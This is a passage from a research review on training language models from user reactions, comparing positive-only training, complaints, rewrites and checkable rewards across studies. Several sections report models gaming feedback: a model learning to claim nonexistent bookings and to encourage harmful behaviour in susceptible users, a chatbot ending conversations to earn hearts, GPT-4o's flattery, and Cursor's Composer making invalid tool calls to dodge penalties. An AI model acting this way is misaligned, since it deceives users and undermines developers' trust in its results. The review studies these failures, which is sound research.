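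To check the sorting, Li and colleagues had a stronger model relabel 500 points from each category. For the real conversations, its labels matched the originals for 84 percent of the faults, 83 percent of the wishes and 85 percent of the unusable remarks. Roughly one in six points that changed the model's default behaviour may therefore have been in the wrong category. The check measures only agreement between two models, so it would miss any mistakes they share.

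### Rewriting the answer

Jin and colleagues use the complaint to produce a complete new answer. They select follow-ups in which a user retries a request with feedback, and prompt Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to revise its earlier answer using that feedback. They also instruct the model to observe safety guidelines "even if the user suggests otherwise". They then train with DPO, using the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. The training prompts also include a summary of the user's preferences from other conversations.

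To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept only the users' messages and had Llama write the originals. The users had complained about ChatGPT's answers, so a complaint that an essay was too short may accompany a Llama essay that was long enough.

A quality filter removes some of these mismatches. A reward model scores both answers, taking into account the summary of the user's preferences, and the filter discards the pair if the rewrite scores lower. It also discards pairs whose original answer is too short, because unclear requests tend to produce short answers, or scores below a minimum. Finally, it discards pairs in which the rewrite scores too far above the original, since large gaps often come from requests with several possible readings.

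Jin and colleagues report that training with the filter improved results by 23.4 points in a test with real users' requests and 17.7 points on standard benchmarks, though their results tables imply gains of about 22 points on both. Without the filter, the gains were only 2.5 and 3.3 points. Li and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They also trained with DPO on rewrites, but without a reward model to filter them, and both of their models became slightly worse on real conversations.

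The filter may contribute more than the complaints do. In another version, the model regenerated each answer without access to the complaint or its earlier answer, but the procedure was otherwise the same. The next table compares the two versions. In the test with users' requests, OpenAI's o3 compared each answer with the one ChatGPT had given.

| Version | Users' requests, wins against ChatGPT | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
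|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| New answers without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites that use the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

Almost none of the gain on the standard benchmarks came from users' feedback, but the complaint accounted for 5.7 of the 19.5 points gained on users' own requests. So the complaints mostly helped the model suit individual users, which fits the large share of wishes among them.

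Jin and colleagues also compared DPO with supervised training on the rewrites alone. They present this as a comparison of reinforcement learning with supervised learning, but it also tests whether failures help once a better answer is available. DPO did better in both kinds of test. They attribute this to the rejected answers, which also show the model what to avoid. The conditions were unusually good for learning from failures, because every rejected answer came with an alternative that a reward model had scored at least as high.

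A mathematics experiment tested less informative complaints, using 10,000 solutions in which human annotators had marked errors. A simulated user pointed out the first faulty step, for example by writing "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error," but did not correct it. After training on solutions rewritten in response to these complaints, the model's average score on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. Knowing where the error is may be enough if the model can work out the correction itself. However, every complaint concerned a real error, and the experiment did not include a comparison in which the model rewrote solutions without being told which step was wrong.

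### When the user is wrong or only writes "no"

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Canberra", and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney." If this reply reduces the model's probability of "Canberra" from 0.95 to 0.40, the log-ratio is about −0.9, and self-distillation teaches the model the user's mistake. If the reply barely changed the probability, the model would receive almost no update. How well the method protects against false corrections therefore depends on how easily users can persuade the model to abandon a right answer.

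Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about users and models, the log-ratio of an answer reflects how much this user would value it. So even in the ideal case, the method learns what the user wants, which may be wrong. Sorting the feedback does not solve this either, because a model that believes the user may classify a false correction as a fault in the answer. The rewriting method's reward model may reject a false correction, but the previous section showed that model judges also overrule users who are right.

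Language models often give in to users, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Not One Belief* (2026) finds that, for short factual answers, almost all of the influence comes from the answer a user states, and saying that the model is wrong adds little. A confident false correction may therefore work about as well as a true one. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes users who merely insist from those who give evidence, and warns that training a model to resist the first group can make it less responsive to evidence.

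If the user only writes "no", the complaint contains no alternative answer. *Not One Belief* reports that such challenges make models abandon right answers but do not make them correct wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that such challenges can lead a model to correct itself if it is allowed to reason before it replies. Self-distillation does not let the model reason first, because it only assigns probabilities to an existing answer. Its prompt also contains the complaint without the complete answer it refers to. At the first token, the prompt includes the user's later "no" but no indication of what the user rejected, so the probabilities should barely change.

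Li and colleagues instruct their model to classify a reaction that requests no change as unusable, so it produces no update. Their method therefore discards a failure that receives only a bare "no", as positive-only training does. They also had a model assess the first follow-up in each real conversation, and only 50 percent were relevant, specific and clear enough to act on. With simulated users, the figure was 97 percent, so experiments with simulated feedback probably overstate what a developer can learn from a real log.

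## When the positive signal is wrong: polite thanks and approval buttons

In positive-only training, the model learns to imitate every response that passes the filter, so the method's main weakness is false positives, which are bad responses that a user approved of or that a feedback decoder misclassified as approved. A shopper who has given up on an assistant may still thank it for trying, and a filter that looks for thanks then keeps the failed attempt as a training example.

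### When false positives do harm

Some false positives do little damage. Let *g* be the share of good responses that pass the filter and *m* the share of bad ones. If the retrained model gives the approved responses in the same proportions as the log, each round multiplies the odds of a bad response by

*m* / *g*.

With the rates from the earlier Bayesian example, *m* is 5 percent and *g* is 90 percent, so the odds of a wrong response fall by a factor of 18. A model that was wrong 40 percent of the time would be wrong less than 4 percent of the time after one round, even though it had imitated some errors. Real training seldom improves a model that much, but the error rate still falls whenever good responses pass more often than bad ones.

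This calculation relies on averages. If a round yields only a few approved responses, one bad response can make up most of the training data. If bad responses pass the filter more often than good ones, *m*/*g* is above 1 and every round makes the model worse, no matter how much data the developer collects.

### Small models that learn overnight

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a single-author preprint, studied both problems in small models retrained every night on their own work. Language models or fixed rules played all the users, and Kongsilp designed most of these simulated users. The results show how such training can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users.

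Most of the experiments used WebShop, a simulated online shop. A model with 0.6 billion parameters worked through 30 shopping requests a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then decided which attempts to use as training examples. Each night, training on the new examples and some recent ones adjusted a small set of weights added to the model. The model was regularly tested on 50 requests that it never trained on, and scored from 0 to 100. The paper covers 127 runs of 14 days to a year, usually with three to five runs per condition.

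The judge with access to the true outcome gives an upper bound, since a deployed system would rarely have one. Kongsilp proposes a feedback decoder, a separate model that stays fixed during a run. Its input includes the user's request, words and next move, but not what the shopping model did. The table shows the average exam score after 14 days for each judge, including three successive versions of the decoder.

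| Judge | Simulated user | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Plain | 63.2 |
| User's verdict, read without error | Plain | 41.6 |
| The shopping model itself | Plain | 27.0 |
| The shopping model itself, with the user's words | Plain | 23.1 |
| No training | Plain | 14.2 |
| Decoder, first version | Plain | 39.7 |
| Decoder, second version | Realistic | 22.5 |
| Decoder, third version | Realistic | 45.1 |

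The rows come from four experiments with somewhat different settings, so small differences between rows mean little. The training also used some failed attempts, so it was not positive-only. When any judge except the true outcome rejected an attempt, the model could try once more. A successful retry became a lesson, and DPO also trained the model to prefer it to the failed attempt. These retries may explain part of the gap to the upper bound.

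The models that judged themselves improved quickly and then declined. Without the user's words, they averaged 55 on day 7 and about half that a week later. In a separate experiment, five models judged themselves with the user's words for a year. Their scores peaked at 52 around day 6 and fell to 5 by the end of the year. Over 14 days, between 17 and 47 percent of the self-judged lessons were failed attempts.

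### Polite thanks for a failed attempt

The plain user either said nothing or described the outcome in a fixed sentence. Kongsilp then introduced a more realistic user. When the model had bought nothing, this user gave up about half the time, repeated the request about 30 percent of the time and otherwise stayed silent. A language model worded this user's reactions to suit a personality, such as polite or blunt.

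One of these users asked for men's loafers under $60, and the model bought nothing. The user replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The second version of the decoder gave this reaction its top score with a confidence of 0.92, so the failed attempt became a training example.

Three of the five runs with this decoder dropped to a score of 0 to 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each of them had learned from one to three polite give-ups that night. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the experiment's upper bound of 62.

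In this shop, a collapsed model is one that has stopped buying. Before training, the model completed a purchase in 19 percent of exam tasks and usually ran out of its 15 steps. When the true outcome was used to judge its attempts, it bought something in 99 percent of tasks by day 14, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. Collapsed models bought something in 4 percent of tasks. Successful attempts mostly taught the model to press the buy button, and abandoned attempts taught it to keep browsing.

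The training procedure made this worse by treating every step as a separate example, so a failed attempt of 15 steps counted five times as much as a purchase made in three. Kongsilp repeated the experiment, weighting each attempt equally and waiting until five new lessons had accumulated before training. Two of the five runs still ended with scores of 0 to 3.

A collapsed model produces only failures, so any approval the decoder finds must be false, and training on these false positives keeps the model collapsed. In the three collapsed runs, failed attempts made up 96 to 100 percent of the lessons.

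This loop also inflates the paper's main correlation. Across 97 runs, the share of failures among a run's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its exam score on day 14. (A value of −1 would mean runs with more failures always scored lower.) Kongsilp acknowledges that this correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model can supply only failures. Without the runs judged by the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61.

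The first night gives better evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a decoder, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 0 to 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never learned from anything.

The decoder in Chen and colleagues' tangram game made similar mistakes without such consequences. Each variant learned from hundreds of games per round, so a single mistake had little influence, while Kongsilp's models had at most six lessons on the first night when a decoder was the judge.

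### The cost of abstaining

The third version of the decoder first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. It excludes thanks for the effort, sarcasm, reluctant acceptance, silence and moving on without comment. The decoder scores only the clear verdicts, and the model learns nothing from the other reactions.

Kongsilp compared the second and third versions on reactions recorded in the earlier runs. The second version classified 15.8 percent of give-ups and polite complaints as success, and the third only 1.0 percent. But the third also missed more real approval, recognising 59 percent of plain acceptances compared with the second's 70 percent. The comparison somewhat favours the third version, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the second one fail and its labelling guide includes an example almost identical to the message about the loafers.

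A larger decoder would not necessarily interpret people's reactions more accurately. Kongsilp used a 32-billion-parameter model to write some of the reactions and to create training labels. Even with the new guide, the model labelled about half of its own politely unhappy and sarcastic messages as approval.

With the third version, four of five models scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, against an upper bound of 63. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single give-up on the first night. The other four dropped to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, while the upper bound stayed at 62. Only 2 to 10 percent of their lessons were failures, so false positives are not an obvious explanation.

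The shortage of lessons may have contributed. The four models learned from about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the judge knew the true outcome, and they used only 10 to 13 percent of their own good attempts. But in an earlier experiment, models with even fewer lessons kept their gains for 14 days. Kongsilp does not settle on a cause and proposes a test in which the judge that knows the true outcome may accept only two lessons a day.

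Another possible cause is that the models overfitted to the same few dozen shopping trips through repetition. Each night's training includes the 150 most recent examples, and a lesson on WebShop supplies three or four of them. Each lesson therefore stays in training for about three weeks at two lessons a day, compared with about two days at 20 a day.

A strict filter is more practical with many users. A developer who pools the logs of a million people can discard most of the approvals and still have plenty left to train on, but a model that learns from one person on one device would have too few.

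### When users cannot see the outcome

Kongsilp also tested the third decoder on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a model talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or orders in a database. Success depends on the final state of the database, which the customer never sees. In one conversation, a customer asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights. The model did not complete the task, but the customer called the result perfect and said thank you. The decoder correctly identified the customer as satisfied, although the customer was mistaken about the flights.

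Before any training, 20 of the 34 conversations that the decoder accepted had failed. The problem was worst for airline requests, where the decoder accepted 6 percent of the successful conversations and 30 percent of the failed ones. The ratio *m*/*g* was therefore about 5, so training on the accepted conversations should make failures more common. This may be partly because some airline requests break the company's rules, and customers are unlikely to praise a correct refusal. For retail orders, the decoder accepted 50 percent of the successes and 6 percent of the failures, a ratio of 0.12.

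This experiment had no retries, so training used only positive signals. Over 30 days, 80 percent of the lessons were failures that customers had thanked the model for. The share of exam tasks solved by a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 23 to 4 percent, averaged over three runs. The 0.6-billion-parameter model learned from slightly fewer conversations and declined less, from 21 to 15 percent.

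Abstaining could not prevent this, because the thanks were clear and sincere. Penalising conversations that drew complaints would not have affected these lessons either, since the customers had not complained about them.

Even when the larger model trained only on conversations that had truly succeeded, its overall score fell from 23 to 13 percent. About three quarters of those conversations were airline requests, which it already handled better than retail requests, the only other kind it practised. Its airline score rose from 28 to 35 percent, but its score on telecom requests, which it never practised, fell from 32 to 10 percent. This is only suggestive, because there were three runs and the exams were small. A similar problem arose with three-card instructions in the card game, where the tasks that most needed practice supplied the fewest successes.

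*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which simulated users asked a model to book something, and the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error and a thumbs-up when it claimed success. After several rounds of KTO training on both kinds of feedback, the model had learned to report bookings that did not exist.

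Here the negative feedback made the problem worse by punishing honesty. Preliminary experiments with a form of expert iteration, which imitates successful responses, gave similar results. Williams and colleagues then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false claims stopped, but the model began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

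They also simulated a chatbot that gives therapy-like advice. Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while treating the others normally. The ratio *m*/*g* can therefore exceed 1 for a small group even when the average looks safe, and a model that can identify the group will adapt to it.

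### Meta's "love" reaction

Polite thanks mislead a decoder because people say thank you even after failures. People also press approval buttons for reasons that have little to do with the quality of an answer, although the buttons seem clearer than thanks.

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used these hearts to train a model that Meta then tested on real users. About 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the probability that a message would receive one, using a million examples, 10 percent of which had a heart.

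In this data, the lack of a heart counts as disapproval, although nearly all good answers also go without one. The reward model therefore learned which kinds of message attract hearts, and it gave high scores to encouraging messages and cheerful farewells. It was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

To train the chatbot, the researchers had it write four answers to each prompt and updated it on the best-scoring one. This method is closely related to filtered fine-tuning. Besides the heart reward, they rewarded helpfulness and safety, using separate reward models trained on annotators' judgements. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight of the heart reward. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

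| Weight of the heart reward | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in a safety test | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The rate of heart reactions rose by 9.7 percent with the moderate weight and by 28 percent with the stronger one. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 percent. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

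The chatbot learned to earn hearts by saying goodbye. Users often left a heart as they finished a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the stronger weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and in one case it repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish.

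Choosing the best of four answers can quickly spread a habit such as saying farewell. If the reward model always preferred answers with a farewell, one round of selection would raise their share from 0.72 percent to about 2.8 percent, the chance that at least one of four answers contains one. The actual training ran for about 10,000 steps, so the other rewards and a penalty for moving away from the starting model must have limited the habit's spread.

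In the live test, users gave more hearts, but the new versions had been trained to get hearts. Han and colleagues do not report whether users of these versions returned more often or complained less. They recommend using the heart reward to evaluate new models only together with tests of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because the reward alone mainly measures positive tone.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

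In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

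Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) reported that the problem seemed to come from the thumbs buttons. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes may have contributed together. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither OpenAI account gives the effect of the thumbs data alone.

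The reward in the GPT-4o update included thumbs-down as well as thumbs-up, so the update is also not a case of positive-only training. A developer who keeps the complaints can therefore still end up with a flattering model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 plain answers receive 80 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, while 1,000 flattering answers receive 120 and 30. Training on approvals alone multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5 in each round. Subtracting the complaints gives 70 for plain answers and 90 for flattering ones, so flattering answers still score higher. Plain answers score higher only if each complaint counts more than twice as much as an approval.

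OpenAI also relied on user approval to decide whether to release the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched it because of those users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. The user test included thumbs feedback, so it had the same weakness as the training.

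After the full release, users' complaints helped reveal the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, says users found the new model overly obsequious. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it had concluded the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company later thanked the people who had spoken up.

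OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, the company later made GPT-5 warmer in response to feedback that it was too formal, and internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

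### What discarded complaints could reveal

Complaints can carry information that approvals lack. Before training on hearts, Han and colleagues measured how well several kinds of feedback predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of thumbs-down on the first day was associated with 7 percent lower odds of staying. The same rise in hearts was associated with 8 percent higher odds, and in thumbs-up with 5 percent higher odds. These are correlations, but they suggest that the complaints, which the heart reward did not use, were about as informative as the hearts.

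More recent data from Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of complaints. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used a language model to find conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements or lead the user to act against their values. For example, the assistant might confirm that someone is the victim of a conspiracy, or write messages to a partner that the user sends word for word.

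Users approved of such conversations more often than average in all three categories. Approval was also above average when the transcript suggested that the user had actually come to hold a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words or adopted its value judgements, and many of those transcripts contained signs of regret.

So users complain about this kind of harm, but mainly after they notice it. Positive-only training would discard the conversations that users regretted and keep similar ones whose users had not yet seen a problem. Training on complaints would provide some warning of this harm, but not of false beliefs that users still held. Sharma and colleagues point out that the ratings apply to whole conversations, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

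Discarding only some failures can also create a new way to game the reward. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and the developers at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never received a negative reward.

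If a success earns +1, an ordinary failure −1 and a discarded example 0, a model that would succeed with probability *q* earns 2*q* − 1 on average from a real attempt. A broken call is discarded and earns 0, so it earns a higher reward than a real attempt whenever *q* is below one half. Jackson and colleagues fixed this problem by counting broken calls as failures.

Pure positive-only training does not have this loophole. If every failure earns 0, an honest attempt earns *q* on average, which is never less than the 0 a broken call earns. The loophole appears when a developer penalises some failures and drops others. Most of the methods in this report that use negative feedback do this when a reaction is unclear.

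Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The developers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward. They judge new versions by counting dissatisfied follow-up messages and checking whether the model's edits remain in the user's code. A programmer may thank the model for an edit out of politeness, but is less likely to keep code that doesn't work. In a live test, edits remained 2.3 percent more often and dissatisfied messages fell by 3.1 percent.

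## When failures do teach: checkable outcomes and small sets of choices

A user's complaint may be unjustified, and even a justified one may not show what the response should have been. Researchers can study these problems separately by using tasks with reliable labels. In mathematics, a program can compare a model's final answer with the known solution, so a −1 almost always means the answer was wrong. If training on failures still causes trouble, ambiguous feedback cannot be the reason.

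### Training only on wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues found that training on wrong answers keeps a model's output varied. They also measured how many problems such a model solves. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. For each batch, the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a program marked them. They trained one version only on right answers, another only on wrong ones, and two more on both, one with PPO and one with GRPO, which are common training methods.

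The table shows the share of problems answered correctly in a single attempt and the share answered correctly at least once in 256 attempts. AIME 2025 is a harder test with 30 problems.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
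| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training on wrong answers alone raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points. Training on right answers alone raised it almost as much when the model had one attempt per problem, but with 256 attempts the model solved fewer MATH problems than before training. On AIME, the versions differed by at most four problems at 256 attempts.

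Penalties worked here because the model could already solve most of the problems. Before training, it found a right answer to 96.9 percent of the MATH problems within 256 attempts. When wrong answers lose probability, some of it goes to right answers that already had a reasonable probability. In the earlier example with ten pictures, the right answer was one of eight unlikely options, and penalizing the wrong guess made the right answer even less likely.

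Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, which can reason at length before answering, with that mode switched off. After training on wrong answers alone, it solved 94.0 percent of the MATH problems on the first attempt, close to the 94.5 percent it reaches with the mode on. Training on right answers alone did not improve its performance.

However, performance declined when training on wrong answers continued for hundreds of steps. Adding right answers, at a tenth of the weight of wrong ones, prevented the decline. Chen and colleagues had done the reverse in the tangram game with live users, giving failures a tenth of the weight of successes.

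*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found a smaller benefit from training on failures alone. With 32 attempts, a Qwen model trained this way only matched one trained with DAPO, a method related to GRPO that uses both successes and failures. The paper concludes that the advantage Zhu and colleagues found is limited to certain models. It also reports that training on only successes or only failures damages a model's reasoning, and that the damage grows as training continues.

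### Why successes reduce variety

Training only on successes (rewards of 1 and 0) and training only on failures (rewards of 0 and −1) would have the same effect with unlimited fresh answers, because the rewards differ only by a constant. Real training uses a limited number of answers and makes several updates per batch, so the effects can differ.

Suppose a problem has two right solutions, A and B, each with a probability of 0.3, and one wrong solution, C, with a probability of 0.4. If the model writes C, a penalty lowers C's logit by 0.6 and raises those of A and B by 0.3 each. If it writes A, a reward raises A's logit by 0.7 but lowers B's by 0.3, although B is just as good. Rewarding only right solutions and penalizing only wrong ones have the same average effect on the logits of A, B and C, which change by +0.12, +0.12 and −0.24 per sample. Over a few samples, however, rewards give a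 lead to whichever right solution happens to appear more often, which then makes it appear more often still, while penalties on C do not create such a lead.

A user who sees only one answer may not notice the loss of variety. But the loss can hold back later rounds of training, because alternatives that the model no longer produces cannot receive approval.

### Problems with no right answer

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested how close positive-only training comes to methods that use failures. The simplest version, RAFT, samples four answers per problem, fine-tunes the model on the correct ones, and repeats with the new model. RAFT++ adds the inverse propensity weight and limits how much one batch can change the model. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

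| Method | Trains on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Only if the problem also has a right answer | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO and beat plain REINFORCE. It learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed as its output became less varied, and GRPO overtook it. When Xiong and colleagues let RAFT++ raise the probability of a token by up to 28 percent per batch instead of 20, its output stayed more varied and its later results improved. Training on successes alone may therefore provide part of the benefit of training on failures.

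In tests of why REINFORCE did worse than GRPO, REINFORCE improved most when it was no longer trained on problems where all sampled answers were wrong, and dropping problems with only right answers helped little. So penalties can harm training even when every penalized answer is wrong.

Such problems contribute nothing in GRPO, because it subtracts the average reward for the problem from the reward for each answer. If all four answers receive −1, the average is also −1 and each answer ends up with 0. If one answer is right and receives +1, the average is −0.5, so the right answer ends up with +1.5 and each wrong one with −0.5, before GRPO rescales them all by the same factor. The success then counts as much as the three failures together, whereas in plain REINFORCE the failures together would count three times as much as the success.

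If a model cannot solve a problem at all, every answer gets the same reward, and equal rewards produce no update on average. Four sampled answers still push the model, but in a random direction. This fits Xiong and colleagues' explanation that such failures produce noisy and misleading updates. Abdolmaleki and colleagues derive an objective that leads to the same conclusion. Its divergence term should ideally be weighted by one divided by the reference model's failure rate. If the reference model always fails, this term exactly cancels the penalties and the model does not change.

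The difficulty of the problems may explain why training on failures alone worked so well for Zhu and colleagues. Their untrained model got at least one of eight answers right on 88.4 percent of the MATH test problems, so it got only wrong answers on about 12 percent. Xiong and colleagues' untrained Llama model averaged 13.1 percent on its tests. If it had a 13.1 percent chance of answering each training problem correctly, all four of its answers to a problem would be wrong 57 percent of the time, and more often if some problems were harder than others.

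This result matters for deployed systems because a log usually contains only one response per context. Every failure then looks like a problem the model never gets right, since the developer cannot tell whether another attempt would have succeeded. GRPO could not learn from such a log, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and with only one response the difference is always zero.

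Xiong and colleagues also suspect that judging a whole solution by its final answer is too coarse, since most of the steps in a wrong solution may be right. To choose failures more carefully, *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, and uses them as negative examples. A developer can produce such examples in large numbers only if a program can confirm that the answers are wrong.

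### When the checker makes mistakes

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies checkers whose rejections are reliable but whose approvals are not. A software test, for example, can show that a program has faults but not that it has none. The method trains only on rejected answers and adjusts the penalties for each problem according to how many answers the checker did not reject. It had the best average result with both models tested, ahead of the weighted method from Zhu and colleagues. GRPO did better than it with one of the models on the benchmark where the checker missed the most wrong answers.

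In feedback from people, by contrast, negative labels are often less reliable than positive ones. This was true of the decoder's labels in the tangram game, for example. In such cases, the same preference for the more reliable label supports training on successes.

But random errors alone do not favour either kind of training. As before, let *f* be the share of right responses that draw a negative and *m* the share of wrong ones that draw a positive. With positive-only training, a right response earns 1 − *f* on average and a wrong one *m*. With negative-only training, they earn −*f* and −(1 − *m*). In both cases, the right response earns more by

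1 − *f* − *m*.

If *f* is 10 percent and *m* is 5 percent, errors shrink the average update by 15 percent but do not change its direction. At the rates Poelitz and colleagues measured, 35 percent of the update remains if people can see the board, and less than 1 percent if they cannot.

This calculation assumes fresh responses and the same error rates in every context, and most human feedback meets neither assumption. If many users ask for "the bird" when two pictures look like birds, they may keep rejecting a reasonable pick, and collecting more data would not correct the error. The gains from training on wrong mathematics answers therefore do not carry over directly to user complaints, even if only a small share of them are unjustified.

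### Negotiations that end with or without a deal

In some conversations, a program can record the outcome but not who was responsible for it. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on six negotiation games, such as selling an item or dividing camping supplies. A fixed copy of the same model played the other side, so no people took part. In each of four rounds, the model held 400 conversations and was then retrained on them.

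One version imitated its own messages from conversations that ended in agreement. Another used KTO, with messages from those conversations marked as desirable and those from the other conversations as undesirable. The score depends on the value of the deal and falls by 10 percent with each further turn. Selling a $40 item for $32 scores 0.80 immediately but 0.47 after five more turns. Failing to reach a deal scores 0. The table shows scores on new scenarios, averaged over three runs.

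| Training | Selling an item | Splitting money | Dividing objects | Camping supplies | Job offer | Project alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Agreements only | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| KTO on both outcomes | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Predicted outcomes | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

KTO beat positive-only training in all six games, although it had done worse in the tangram game with live users. One reason may be that agreement is a weak filter. A seller who accepts almost any price also reaches an agreement, and the model learns to imitate that seller. In the money game, the untrained model already reached agreement in close to 95 percent of conversations, so the filter kept nearly every conversation and the score hardly changed.

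KTO still improved in that game, even though the first round could have contained only about 20 failures. Those failures may have been very informative. But as in the tangram game, the comparison does not isolate their effect, because KTO also treats successes differently from supervised training.

The outcome label was also an imperfect measure of the model's performance. The other side may refuse a fair offer, and KTO then penalises every message the model wrote in that conversation. The results suggest that failures can help despite this ambiguity. But the simulated partner always followed the same policy, so its refusals were probably more consistent than those of real customers, who differ from one another and may adapt to the model.

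In five of the six games, the best method instead used failures to help a second model learn what leads to a bad result. Jiang and colleagues trained this model to predict the final score from the conversation so far and the next message. The negotiating model then wrote several new messages at the same point in a logged conversation, and GRPO favoured those with higher predicted scores. Training did not penalise the old messages. Writing several messages in the same context also allowed a comparison that a log doesn't provide.

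A developer could apply this method to conversations with people, because it needs no simulated user during training. Its success would depend on how well the second model predicts people's behaviour. Jiang and colleagues warn that a model that almost never reaches agreement may need better prompts or supervised training first.

### Code suggestions that programmers reject

Negative feedback from real users is easier to use when the model has the option to do nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes such a case. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, predicts a programmer's next edit and can show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. If the model's confidence is too low, it can show nothing.

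In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

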